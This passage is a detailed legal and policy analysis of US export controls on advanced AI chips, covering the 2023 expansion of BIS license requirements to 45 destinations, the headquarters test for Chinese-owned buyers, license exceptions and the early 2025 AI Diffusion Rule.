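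BIS instead added "or Macau" throughout the chip rules, including the license requirement, the limits on license exceptions, the foreign direct product rule and the controls on supercomputers and chip factories. Later rules must still name Macau separately wherever they rely on D:5, which does not include it. But a license requirement for all D:1 or D:4 destinations covers shipments to Macau without naming it.

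### The two gaps

By October 2023, BIS had identified two ways Chinese companies could get around a control based on shipments to China. One was to obtain chips through a third country. BIS was particularly concerned about countries with commercial and research ties to China in AI.

Suppose a distributor in Taiwan sold 500 A100s to a trading company in Malaysia, which then sent them to Shenzhen. The second shipment needed a US license because the chips were going to China, but the first did not unless the distributor knew they would be sent on to China. Without an application for the first sale, BIS would have no chance to ask who the trading company was or why it wanted the chips. If the trading company then shipped them without a license, BIS would have to discover the shipment some other way.

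The other gap let Chinese companies legally use the chips outside China. A company could set up a subsidiary in Singapore, buy the chips there and install them in a local data center. Neither the seller nor the subsidiary generally needed a license, because the chips never went to China. Engineers in Beijing could then use them over the internet to train the same AI models they would have trained on chips in China. BIS cited "credible open source reporting" that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad. It did not name the companies or estimate how many chips were involved.

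Better enforcement could have reduced the first problem but could not have solved the second, because the subsidiary was not breaking any rule. BIS responded in October 2023 by requiring licenses for many more destinations and for buyers headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power from a foreign cloud provider without owning any chips. A commenter on the October 2022 rule had warned that they could use such services to avoid the supercomputer controls, and might even be able to use computers in the United States. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering how to regulate the practice.

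### The 2023 letters to Nvidia and AMD

Before BIS changed the published rules, the US government privately extended chip controls to some other countries. Under several provisions of the EAR, BIS can notify a company that it needs a license for particular exports, even if the general rules do not require one. Exporters call these notices "is informed" letters. The October 2022 rule included such a provision for supercomputers and chip factories. A senior BIS official must give or direct the notice, and if it is oral, BIS must follow up in writing within two working days.

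Nvidia disclosed the new restriction in a quarterly filing dated August 28, 2023. Reuters reported that, according to the company, the government had told it during its second fiscal quarter, which ended on July 30, about an additional license requirement. The requirement covered some A100 and H100 products going to "certain customers and other regions, including some countries in the Middle East." AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, received a similar letter, according to news reports citing an unnamed source.

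The filing did not name the countries or give a reason for the restriction. Arab News' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia to some Middle East countries* compares the restriction with a requirement imposed a year earlier, when officials told Nvidia they were addressing the risk of military use or diversion in China. The earlier requirement covered the same two chips and came several weeks before the October 2022 rule. So in both years, the government restricted Nvidia's sales before BIS issued a rule for all exporters.

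The 2023 letters were probably also meant to keep chips from reaching China, since BIS raised the problem of third countries only a few months later. But the filing does not establish this, and the South China Morning Post reported that the risk posed by exports to the Middle East was not immediately clear.

The commercial effect appears to have been small at first. Nvidia said in a separate statement that the requirement did not affect "a meaningful portion" of its revenue. Countries other than the United States, China and Taiwan accounted for about 13.9 percent of its $13.5 billion in sales for the quarter. Nvidia did not report a separate figure for the Middle East.

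BIS could use a letter to act quickly and to choose particular products, customers and countries without assigning the countries to a group, but the letter applied only to the company that received it. In September 2023 the chip license requirement in the published regulations still named only China and Macau, so a distributor could not have learned from the regulations or from Nvidia's filing which Middle Eastern countries the government was worried about.

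## October 2023: the chip license requirement reaches dozens more countries

On October 17, 2023, a year after its first chip controls, BIS released a rule that expanded the license requirement for exporting advanced AI chips from two destinations to 45. The rule took effect on November 17. It also required a license for buyers headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, even when the chips were going somewhere else.

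### The formula

BIS did not write the names of the new countries into the chip rule. Instead, it applied the license requirement to any destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that is not also in A:5 or A:6. As set arithmetic, this is:

Covered destinations = (D:1 ∪ D:4 ∪ D:5) − (A:5 ∪ A:6)

The symbol ∪ combines the groups, counting each country once even if it is in more than one of them. The minus sign removes any country that is also in either of the two partner groups.

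In November 2023, BIS's table had 23 countries in D:5. D:1 contained 14 destinations that were not in D:5: Macau, Laos, Moldova, Mongolia, Vietnam, Yemen and the eight countries of the Caucasus and Central Asia. D:4 contained ten that were in neither D:1 nor D:5: Bahrain, Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Israel and Cyprus were the only members of the three D groups that were also in A:5 or A:6, so they dropped out:

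23 + 14 + 10 − 2 = 45

| Region | In D:5 | In D:1 or D:4 but not D:5 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, including Egypt | Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Syria | Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, UAE, Yemen |
| Caucasus and Central Asia | None | Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan |
| Eastern Europe | Belarus, Russia | Moldova |
| Rest of Asia | Afghanistan, Burma, Cambodia, China, North Korea | Laos, Macau, Mongolia, Pakistan, Vietnam |
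| Rest of Africa | Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Libya, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Zimbabwe | None |
| Americas | Cuba, Haiti, Venezuela | None |
| Total | 22 | 23 |

China and Macau were already under the license requirement, so the rule added 43 countries. A client alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, *NOT Letting The Chips Fall Where They May* (2023), lists 42 because it leaves out Sudan, which the Bureau of Industry and Security includes in its table of Group D.

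For some of the 43, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea, the rule changed little because other US controls already restricted the chips.

### Why some countries were in and others out

Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar came under the rule because they were in D:4. All three were also in D:3, the group for chemical and biological weapons concerns, but BIS did not use that group in the formula. If it had, Taiwan would have needed its A:6 membership to stay off the list, as Israel and Cyprus did. The UAE left D:4 in July 2026.

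Vietnam came under the rule because of D:1. It had left D:5 years earlier, which greatly improved an exporter's chance of getting a license.

Like Saudi Arabia, Israel is in D:4, and chip exports to Israel would have needed licenses if it were not also in A:6. Cyprus was in D:5 and A:6, but BIS removed it from Group D when it corrected the table in May 2024, as Grigg and Giegling note in *BIS Updates Commerce Country Chart* (2024). Since then, Israel has been the only country kept off the license list by its membership in A:6.

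The license requirement did not apply to India, Singapore or Malaysia because none of them was in a D group. India and Singapore are partners, in A:5 and A:6 respectively, but did not need that status to avoid the requirement. Malaysia is in neither A:5 nor A:6. An exporter could therefore send A100s to a Malaysian company in Johor without a license but needed one to send them to an Emirati company in Abu Dhabi.

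### BIS's reasons and how well the groups fit them

BIS said it added all of these countries because chips sent there might end up in China or Macau. It restated the original purpose of each group but did not explain why a concern about missiles would predict the diversion of AI chips. It also did not name any country where diversion had occurred.

Law firms described the purpose in slightly different ways. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* refers to countries with a heightened risk of diversion to China and gives the UAE as an example. According to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Expands Export Controls on Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, BIS wanted to stop firms from countries of concern from obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches. Both explanations make sense for a commercial center such as Dubai, but neither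 does much to explain why the requirement covers Haiti or Eritrea.

D:5 includes countries whose governments are hostile to the United States, such as Iran and North Korea, and countries embargoed because of civil war or political collapse. ArentFox Schiff said that most of the embargoed countries "have more serious problems to worry about" than chips and chipmaking equipment. Exporters probably lost little business from the inclusion of these countries, since few companies were planning large AI data centers there.

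Most D:1 countries are former Soviet republics or communist or formerly communist countries in Asia. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Mongolia, Laos and Vietnam are plausible routes for diversion because they share a land border with China, although BIS did not mention these borders.

The connection is weakest for D:4. The Gulf states were in that group long before the first controls on AI chips, and their membership is not evidence about their data centers or their ties to Chinese AI companies.

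D:4 did, however, cover much of the Middle East, the region the government had singled out in its 2023 letter to Nvidia. BIS probably chose the group for its member countries rather than its subject. By using D:4, it could extend the requirement from the companies that had received letters to all exporters without naming Saudi Arabia or the UAE as a diversion risk.

The formula also left out some places where diversion was a realistic concern, such as Malaysia. A distributor in Taiwan still needed no license to sell A100s to a Malaysian trading company that would send them on to Shenzhen, as long as the distributor did not know they would be sent on and the trading company had no parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The distributor would have needed a license to sell them to a trading company in Jordan.

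BIS estimated that the revised license requirements would produce only about 200 applications a year. It noted that exporters had filed fewer applications under the October 2022 controls than it had forecast.

### Industry's objections

BIS published the October 2023 rule as an interim final rule, setting the requirements before inviting comments on them. The 43 comments discussed in the rule were therefore about the October 2022 controls and did not address the new country list. Several of their objections also apply to that list.

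One commenter warned that the United States would struggle to keep its technological lead if it acted alone and alienated allies and trading partners. BIS replied that discussions with allies had contributed to its changes. Another commenter wanted BIS to number the chip entries in the 900 series, which marks unilateral US controls. BIS refused because it planned to propose the controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members would then adopt them.

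Some companies argued that their own compliance programs made further controls unnecessary. BIS answered that such programs are "designed to follow the rules as they are written" and cannot replace regulation. This reply was strong for third countries because, before November 2023, even a careful exporter could legally sell A100s in Dubai without a license, as long as it had no reason to think the chips were going on to China.

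Other commenters feared that foreign manufacturers would stop using American technology to avoid US jurisdiction. BIS declined to narrow the foreign direct product rules but promised to watch for signs of such a shift. Commenters also asked for more time to prepare for new rules. BIS said a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts, and it allowed about a month for most of the 2023 changes.

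The most general complaint was that the October 2022 rule was too complex. A commenter said that only a small group of experts could fully understand it, and that companies without such experts would either break it by accident or give up legal sales to be safe. BIS disagreed, but said it had simplified some provisions. It also argued that focused controls can be more complex than broad ones, such as controls on an entire country, and that it had chosen focused controls to protect civilian trade. The new destination rule was closer to a broad control because it covered every buyer in 45 places. BIS promised to approve most applications for about half of those places, which kept the rule from stopping most civilian trade.

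BIS made a mistake that lends some support to the complaint. Certain powerful computers under ECCN 4A003 had needed a license on national security grounds for export to every country except Canada. When BIS created the ".z" paragraphs for computers with advanced AI chips, it applied only the new regional stability requirement to them. As a result, a 4A003 computer could lose its national security license requirement for Germany or Malaysia because it contained an AI chip. BIS restored the older controls on April 4, 2024, in a rule correcting the October 2023 changes.

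### Denial for some destinations, approval for others

BIS applied the same license requirement to all 45 destinations but set different review policies. It adopted a presumption of denial for Macau and the 22 covered countries in D:5. It adopted a presumption of approval for the other 22 countries, unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS also created a license exception for less powerful chips.

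| Destination and buyer | Data center chips in 3A090.a, such as the A100 | Less powerful chips and chips not meant for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Any buyer in Macau or a D:5 country | License, presumption of denial | NAC, with notice to BIS |
| Buyer in another covered country, with headquarters or parent in Macau or a D:5 country | License, presumption of denial | NAC, with notice to BIS |
| Any other buyer in another covered country | License, presumption of approval | NAC without notice, renamed ACA in April 2024 |
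| Buyer in a country outside the formula, with no headquarters or parent in Macau or a D:5 country | No license under the chip rule | No license under the chip rule |

A distributor that wants to send 3,000 A100s to a Saudi company in Riyadh has to apply for a license, but it can expect to get one unless BIS finds a problem. If the buyer in Riyadh is instead a subsidiary of a company in Shanghai, the distributor can expect a refusal.

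Even under a presumption of approval, the distributor must identify the buyer, submit the order and wait for a decision before shipping. The government also gets information about the sale that it would not otherwise have had.

### NAC and ACA: exceptions for less powerful chips

License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) covers two kinds of chips. The first is the 3A090.b class, which BIS described as less powerful but still useful for training large AI systems if the developer has enough resources. For example, Nvidia's A30 data center chip performs about 165 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 165 × 16, or 2,640, and its performance density is about 3.2.

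NAC also covers chips that exceed the 3A090.a limits but are not designed or marketed for data centers. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, with a TPP of roughly 5,300, is one example. The exception does not cover data center chips in 3A090.a, such as the A100 and H100.

To use NAC for China, an exporter must have a written purchase order and notify BIS at least 25 calendar days before shipping. BIS and other agencies review the notice, and if they refuse use of the exception, the exporter has to apply for a license. BIS expected about 3,000 notices a year, 15 times the number of license applications it expected from the revised requirements. ArentFox Schiff doubted that BIS could meet the 25-day deadline, since some BIS decisions on licenses for China had taken years.

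Exporters shipping to covered countries other than Macau and those in D:5 could use NAC without notifying BIS, unless the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in Macau or a D:5 country. The name "Notified Advanced Computing" was confusing for these shipments, and in April 2024 BIS moved them to a separate exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA). A company sending A30s to a Vietnamese university would now use ACA, while one sending them to a university in Beijing would use NAC. ACA also covers transfers within a country, including within China, without notice.

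The April 2024 rule also settled several practical questions about NAC:

- An exporter can send a single notice for several shipments if they contain the same items for the same end user and stay within the stated value and quantity.
- The notice must give the chip's TPP and performance density and include a data sheet or similar document showing its design purpose and how the company markets it.
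- The 25-day clock stops if BIS loses its funding in a government shutdown, or if a disaster or a computer failure lasting several days prevents it from working.

Exporters cannot use either exception for countries under broader embargoes and sanctions, such as Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Iran and Syria. Most other end-use and end-user controls still apply, including those on military users.

BIS also asked the public for technical ways to exempt some chips from the controls. One example was a product containing up to 256 AI chips that could communicate quickly with one another but could exchange data with the outside at no more than one gigabyte per second. A customer could use such a product for small or medium training runs but would struggle to combine many of them to train the largest models. If this worked, the controls could depend more on a chip's capabilities and less on its location.

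### Foreign-made chips and supply chains

The wider license requirement would have had little effect without a change to the foreign direct product rule. The rule had previously generally covered only chips known to be going to China or Macau, so A100s shipped directly from Taiwan to Dubai might have been outside US jurisdiction.

BIS therefore replaced the reference to China and Macau with the formula it used for the license requirement. A foreign-made chip now came under the EAR if it met the test for US technology and was going to one of the 45 destinations. It also came under the EAR if it was going into a computer, component or other equipment for one of those destinations, unless that product was classified as EAR99. The rule applied worldwide for buyers headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

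BIS applied some chip controls to fewer countries than the full formula covered. It extended its end-use controls on supercomputers and advanced chip factories only to Macau and D:5. The foreign direct product rule for supercomputers still applied only to China and Macau. BIS at first gave the wrong list of countries for this rule in a model certificate, and corrected it in April 2024. Companies sending parts for supercomputers therefore had to check a different set of countries than companies sending AI chips did.

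A contract manufacturer may not know enough about a customer's design to calculate its TPP, so BIS added a red flag that is easier to check. It applies when a design for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country has more than 50 billion transistors and uses high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory placed close to the processor. The A100 has about 54 billion transistors. The factory can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying its area by the typical number of transistors per square millimeter. If the result is below 50 billion, the factory can be confident that the design is under the limit.

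BIS also required US exporters to put the chips' classification on the commercial invoice, including whether a chip falls under 3A090.a or 3A090.b. A distributor in Dubai that receives a server can then see from the invoice that it may need a license to resell the server.

Some companies in the covered countries only assemble, test or distribute chips for customers elsewhere. BIS gave them a temporary general license until the end of 2025. Neither they nor the final users could be headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and the final use had to be outside the 45 destinations. Unlike the similar license of October 2022, this one was open to companies headquartered in Vietnam, so a Vietnamese company could test AI chips for a customer in Japan.

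### The 2024 data center authorization

Individual licenses were awkward for a company that planned to fill a data center over several years, because it might need a new license for each purchase order.

BIS already had a program for approving regular buyers in advance. A "validated end user" can receive specified items at specified sites without a license for each shipment. The list that BIS amended in October 2023 includes AMD's Chinese subsidiary and the chipmaker Shanghai Huahong Grace, and each entry gives the eligible ECCNs and the sites' street addresses. BIS rewrote these two entries to exclude the new ".z" products.

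In October 2024, BIS extended the program to data centers in countries where the chips needed a license, except those in D:5. An operator in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi could apply once for a site instead of having its suppliers apply for every order. In return, it had to give the US government detailed information about its ownership, customers and security, and agree to inspections and regular reports. Several US agencies reviewed the applications.

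Under this authorization, the US government approved a particular operator and site, not a whole country. One data center in Abu Dhabi could therefore receive chips without individual licenses, while suppliers to a neighboring one still had to apply for a license for each order.

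## October 2023: licenses for buyers headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, wherever they are

The October 2023 rule also controlled chips based on where the buyer was headquartered. Under § 744.23(a)(3)(i) of the EAR, an exporter needed a license to send advanced computing items to countries outside the 45 covered destinations if it knew the items were for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The same applied if the company's ultimate parent was headquartered there. This test covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt or Singapore, where the destination rule requires no license.

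The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) aimed the headquarters test at Chinese companies' data centers abroad and gave a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider as its example, but the test covers companies of every kind. It originally applied to all advanced computing items, from the A100 to the less powerful 3A090.b chips. The test is still in force, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), although BIS moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to another section of the regulations in January 2025.

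### Which destinations the paragraph covered

Law firms disagreed in their 2023 summaries about which destinations the paragraph covered, and its wording is easy to misread. It applied to items going anywhere "other than those specified in Country Groups D:1, D:4, or D:5", with a parenthesis excluding "any destination also specified in Country Groups A:5 or A:6". A reader could take the parenthesis to exempt partner countries from the headquarters test. On that reading, a Shanghai company could have bought A100s for its German subsidiary without a license, which would have defeated the purpose of the rule.

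The parenthesis actually shortens the list of D-group countries that the test leaves out. In the introduction to the rule, BIS stated that the requirement applies to destinations in A:5 and A:6, and to any other destination outside the three D groups. As set arithmetic:

Destinations under the headquarters test = all foreign destinations − [(D:1 ∪ D:4 ∪ D:5) − (A:5 ∪ A:6)]

The part in square brackets defines the 45 destinations where every buyer already needed a license, so the two halves of the rule leave no gap and don't overlap.

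Israel, which is in D:4 but not on the list of 45, shows why BIS needed the parenthesis. If the headquarters test had left out all D-group countries, neither half of the rule would have covered Israel, and a Chinese company could have bought chips for a data center in Tel Aviv without a license. In a later version of the paragraph, BIS kept the wording for destinations but made its example clearer, describing a Chinese-headquartered provider located outside the D groups.

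The test does not cover sales inside the United States, which are neither exports nor in-country transfers. A Chinese company's subsidiary in California could therefore buy A100s from an American distributor without a license under this paragraph, but would need one to send them to a sister company in Singapore.

### Foreign-made chips and the parties to a sale

BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to these buyers worldwide. Without that extension, the headquarters test would have missed many chips made in Taiwan. Under a note to the rule, the extension applies when a party to the transaction is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or has its ultimate parent there. That party can be, for example, the purchaser, the end user or an "intermediate consignee" that receives the goods on their way to someone else.

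The license requirement itself is worded more narrowly and covers items that are "for" such a company. Suppose a Shanghai company's trading subsidiary in Singapore buys A100s from Taiwan and resells them to a hospital in Germany. The chips are subject to the EAR because the subsidiary is the purchaser. If they go to its warehouse in Singapore first, that shipment is most naturally "for" the subsidiary and needs a license. If they go straight from Taiwan to the hospital and the subsidiary only handles the invoices, it is less clear whether a license is needed, because the paragraph does not explain how "for" applies to middlemen.

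A chip's legal status could now depend on who owned the buyer. To help companies keep track, BIS expanded its voluntary model certificate, introduced in 2022, to cover all the foreign direct product rules. It also clarified that the certificate could pass in either direction along a supply chain, so a distributor could request one from its supplier.

### What the exporter has to know

The license requirement depends on the exporter's "knowledge" at the time of the export, reexport or in-country transfer. Section 772.1 of the EAR defines this to include both positive knowledge that something is true or substantially certain to happen and awareness of a high probability that it is true or will happen. BIS can infer such awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning the facts.

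Suppose a company in Singapore orders A100s from a distributor in Taiwan. If the order form lists a parent company in Beijing, the distributor has positive knowledge. If the form omits the parent but the buyer's engineers use a Beijing cloud company's email addresses, the distributor is probably aware of a high probability that the parent is in China, and it cannot avoid the license requirement by declining to ask. If the buyer has hidden its owner with convincing documents and nothing looks unusual, the distributor may have no knowledge and can ship without a license.

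BIS's general guidance on red flags, described earlier, applies to these sales. But none of the five red flags that BIS added in October 2023 would help a seller discover that a data center company has a Chinese parent. Four of them concern customers that make advanced chips or have links to supercomputers. The fifth, for factories producing chips with more than 50 billion transistors, depends on the factory already knowing where its customer is headquartered. BIS's explanation of that red flag mentions customers with an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, but the regulatory text mentions only customers that are themselves headquartered there.

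BIS gave more detailed advice for a related control on Americans who support chip factories. It suggested reviewing public information, proprietary market data, statements about end use and the capabilities of the items. A seller could check a data center buyer in a similar way, by looking at company registers and annual reports and asking the buyer to name its ultimate parent in writing.

But a signed statement may not be enough. When a commenter asked whether a customer's certification would satisfy a different part of § 744.23, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that how much due diligence is enough depends on the facts of the transaction. It added that companies may not "self-blind" or structure a transaction to avoid a license requirement.

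Resellers are a further difficulty because they may have both Chinese-owned and other customers. BIS addressed a similar problem for chipmaking equipment in April 2024. It said that a supplier who knows some of its products will go to chip factories in Macau or a D:5 country, but not which ones, needs a license for the whole shipment unless it can identify the products that will go elsewhere. This answer concerned a stricter provision, so it does not settle the question for AI chips, but it suggests that a distributor should find out who a reseller's customers are before shipping.

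### The meaning of "headquartered" and "ultimate parent"

The October 2023 rule did not define either term. BIS amended the EAR's definitions section only to update a note on the unrelated term "specially designed". It asked the public how to define companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and whether exporters could get the information they needed to identify such companies.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents more than 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue, responded by asking whether BIS intended a simple, objective test, such as the place of incorporation, or a "nexus" test that weighs several kinds of connection to a country. A test based on incorporation would be easy for exporters to apply, since that information is usually public. A nexus test could consider where the executives work or where most of the staff are, but two careful exporters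 might reach different answers about the same buyer.

A test based only on place of incorporation would fit the rule's purpose poorly, because it could miss the companies that BIS gave as its example. Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest cloud providers, have parent companies incorporated in the Cayman Islands, which are not in D:5. The ordinary meaning of "headquartered" also suggests the place from which people run a company. But the rule gives exporters no guidance on a company whose chief executive works in Singapore, whose board meets in Hong Kong and whose engineers are mostly in Beijing.

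"Ultimate parent" ordinarily means the company at the top of a chain of ownership. The rule does not set a percentage of shares that makes one company another's parent, and it does not mention the companies in the middle of the chain. Suppose a data center company headquartered in Singapore belongs to a holding company in Hong Kong, which belongs to a company headquartered in London. The EAR treat Hong Kong as part of China, but neither the buyer nor its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so on the wording of the test the distributor needs no license.

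The owners of a Shanghai company could also place a new holding company in Singapore above it. The ultimate parent of the Shanghai company's foreign subsidiaries would then arguably be in Singapore. Whether the test still covers those subsidiaries depends on where the holding company is "headquartered", an undefined term.

### The April 2024 corrections

BIS corrected the October rule on April 4, 2024, and added the headquarters wording to several other provisions. It did not define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent".

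One change extended a limit on license exceptions in § 740.2. Exporters shipping advanced computing items to the 45 destinations could already use only a short list of exceptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security applied the same limit to shipments to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, wherever the companies are located. The list includes NAC and ACA, the exceptions for less powerful chips, and certain exceptions for replacement parts and for the US government, but not STA, the exception for partner countries. An exporter might therefore be able to use STA to send a server containing AI chips to a German company, if the server needed a license for another reason, but not to a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Germany.

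BIS also wrote the headquarters test into NAC. An exporter sending Nvidia A30s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany can use NAC, but must notify BIS first, as it would for a shipment to Shanghai. This was a clarification, since FAQs that BIS posted in 2023 had already applied NAC to these buyers. BIS also amended § 744.23 to confirm that exporters can use the listed exceptions to overcome the headquarters requirement.

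The corrections left one mismatch between BIS's explanation and the regulation. BIS wrote that ACA would cover in-country transfers to companies that meet the headquarters test, with no notice required, but the text of the exception allows these transfers only within Macau and D:5 countries. NAC covers exports and reexports, not in-country transfers. BIS's explanation would therefore support a Singapore distributor using ACA to sell A30s to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore, but the regulation would not.

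The April rule also clarified how BIS would review license applications under § 744.23:

- BIS applies a presumption of denial to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there, unless one of the policies below applies.
- It applies a presumption of approval to end users headquartered in the United States or an A:5 or A:6 country, if a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country does not own a majority of them.
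- It reviews applications case by case for less powerful chips and for chips not meant for data centers. It does the same if a foreign-made item outside the license requirement performs the same function.

The second policy refers to majority ownership, while the license requirement refers to an ultimate parent. Suppose a Shanghai company controls a Singapore-headquartered firm through a 40 percent stake and special voting rights. If that makes the Shanghai company the firm's ultimate parent, an exporter needs a license to sell the firm A100s. But the exporter can apparently expect approval, because the Shanghai company does not own a majority of the firm.

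### Four buyers

The following examples apply both halves of the rule to an order for 3,000 A100s placed with a distributor in Taiwan. In each example, the distributor knows all the facts, and the buyer is not on the Entity List or subject to other restrictions.

| Buyer | Destination rule, § 742.6(a)(6)(iii) | Headquarters test, § 744.23(a)(3)(i) | License needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Singapore | Does not apply, because Singapore is in no D group | Applies, because the parent is headquartered in China | Yes, presumption of denial |
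| US company's office in Shanghai | Applies, because China is in D:5 | Does not apply to shipments to China | Yes, presumption of denial |
| Singapore-owned data center in Singapore with Chinese customers | Does not apply | Does not apply, because the owner is headquartered in Singapore | No |
| Company founded in China, with its headquarters now in Singapore | Does not apply to shipments to Singapore | Applies only if its headquarters or ultimate parent is still in Macau or a D:5 country | Depends on the move |

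BIS had a case like the cloud company's subsidiary in mind. The subsidiary cannot get the presumption of approval for companies headquartered in A:6 countries, because its parent is Chinese. If it ordered A30s instead, the distributor could use NAC after notifying BIS.

The US company needs a license for its Shanghai office because the chips are going to China. Its American headquarters does not improve its chances, because BIS reviews applications for China under the destination rule in § 742.6, with a presumption of denial for every buyer. The presumption of approval for companies headquartered in the United States is in a different section, § 744.23. The company could put the same chips in its own data center in Singapore without a license. Neither half of the rule required one merely because employees in Shanghai would use the chips over the internet.

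The Singapore-owned data center can buy the chips even if most of its customers are Chinese, because the chips are for the Singaporean company that owns and runs them. The customers receive only computing power. BIS knew about this possibility, and in the 2023 rule it asked cloud providers how they could identify customers who were developing large AI models, and what further regulations might be appropriate. But BIS did not require a license because of such rentals until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, and then only for data centers that supply computing power on a large scale.

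If a Chinese customer instead buys the servers and the data center only supplies space, electricity and cooling, the chips are for the Chinese customer and the distributor needs a license. A contract that reserves all 3,000 chips for one Chinese company for several years is harder to classify. The operator still owns the chips but may have bought them only because of that customer, and it is unclear from the 2023 text whether they are "for" the operator or the customer.

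It doesn't matter where the company that moved to Singapore was founded or what nationality its founders are. The distributor needs no license if the company's management has really moved and no parent company remains in China, but it does need one if a Beijing holding company still owns the company. The case is harder if the company has registered a new head office in Singapore but its executives still work in Beijing. It might count as Singaporean under a test based on incorporation but as Chinese under a nexus test. In any case, the company would still need a license to bring the chips to its offices in China, because the destination rule would apply there.

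### Strengths and weaknesses of the test

The headquarters test's main strength is that a company cannot avoid it by putting its data center in another country. BIS could have tried to close the same gap by requiring licenses for all chip sales to Singapore, Germany and every other country where Chinese companies might build, but that would have burdened thousands of buyers with no connection to China. The headquarters test does not affect most buyers in those countries.

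The headquarters test also covers companies that BIS has not identified. A new subsidiary of a Chinese company falls under it from the day it opens, whereas BIS has to identify a company before adding it to the Entity List. In 2023, a listing also did not automatically extend to separately incorporated subsidiaries. BIS tried to change that in 2025 with the ownership-based Affiliates Rule.

Because the test is so simple, it does not distinguish companies that pose a risk from those that do not. BIS described its target as "entities of concern", but the paragraph does not limit the test to them. Volvo Cars, for example, is headquartered in Gothenburg, but its majority owner, Geely Holding, is headquartered in Hangzhou. As the rule was worded, a distributor needed a license to send A100s to Volvo's engineers in Sweden and could expect a refusal. The test also covers companies from every other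 D:5 country, including countries under embargo because of civil wars.

The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that other governments had not adopted similar end-user controls, even when those governments controlled similar items. Foreign companies could therefore sell to customers that American companies had to refuse. The objection is weaker for advanced AI chips than for many other products, because the foreign direct product rule can cover foreign companies' chips too. The association, whose members lose sales because of the controls, also warned that complex rules lead foreign customers to avoid American products even when no license is needed. That seems more plausible for ordinary components, which have many suppliers, than for Nvidia's best chips.

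A more serious weakness is that buyers can change or hide the facts the test depends on. Moving a data center is expensive, but a company can create a new holding company or transfer its shares fairly cheaply. It can also buy through a local firm whose registered owners are acting on its behalf. Shipping papers usually do not name the buyer's ultimate owner, so inspectors may see nothing wrong. The knowledge standard protects honest sellers from liability when they are deceived, but it also lets the chips through.

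The seller has to consider who the buyer is when the chips ship, but the buyer's ownership can change later. If a Shanghai company then buys the Singaporean owner of a data center, the chips stay in the same building and still belong to the Singaporean company, which is now a subsidiary. A sale of shares is not obviously an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and the 2023 paragraph does not address it. The headquarters test would clearly apply to the new owner's next order, but it might already have several thousand chips.

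## January 2025: a worldwide license requirement and a new list of trusted countries

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license for the most powerful AI chips everywhere outside the United States. It replaced the 2023 formula for these chips with a list of 18 allies, quantity limits for most other countries and continued refusals for Macau and D:5. Exporters had until May 15 to comply, but BIS called off enforcement on May 13.

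### From a list of destinations to the whole world

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had based its earlier chip controls on the view that even small numbers of advanced chips could help the military in China or another country of concern. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) addressed large numbers of chips in other countries. Developers need thousands of chips to train a leading AI model, and BIS wanted the largest clusters to be in places with a low risk of diversion or misuse. It again cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. It also argued that chips could be stolen or diverted even in an allied country with strong export controls.

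The worldwide requirement applied to ".a" items, which are 3A090.a chips such as the A100 and H100 and the computers that contain them. For the less powerful 3A090.b chips, BIS kept the 2023 license requirements. An exporter could send Nvidia A30s to a Polish company in Warsaw without a license, but needed a license or an exception to send A100s.

BIS widened the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items to "any location worldwide", so that a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Germany came under the EAR. It also extended License Exception ACA to most of the world. Otherwise, exporters would have needed a license or another exception to send an RTX 4090 gaming card to Poland, because the card exceeds the 3A090.a limits.

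BIS also used the new country list in a control on model weights, the numerical values that an AI model learns in training. Exporting the unpublished weights of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would require a license, unless a published model was just as capable. BIS adopted a presumption of denial for recipients headquartered outside the listed countries.

### The 18 allies and the partners left out

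BIS put the list in a new Supplement No. 5 to Part 740, separate from the country groups. It consisted of the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and 12 European countries: the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Ireland, Spain and Italy.

This list was much shorter than the existing lists of partners:

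| Group in January 2025 | Foreign members | On the new list | Left off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A:1, Wassenaar Arrangement | 39 | 17 | 22 |
| A:5, close partners | 37 | 17 | 20 |
| A:6, other partners | 8 | 1 (Taiwan) | 7 |

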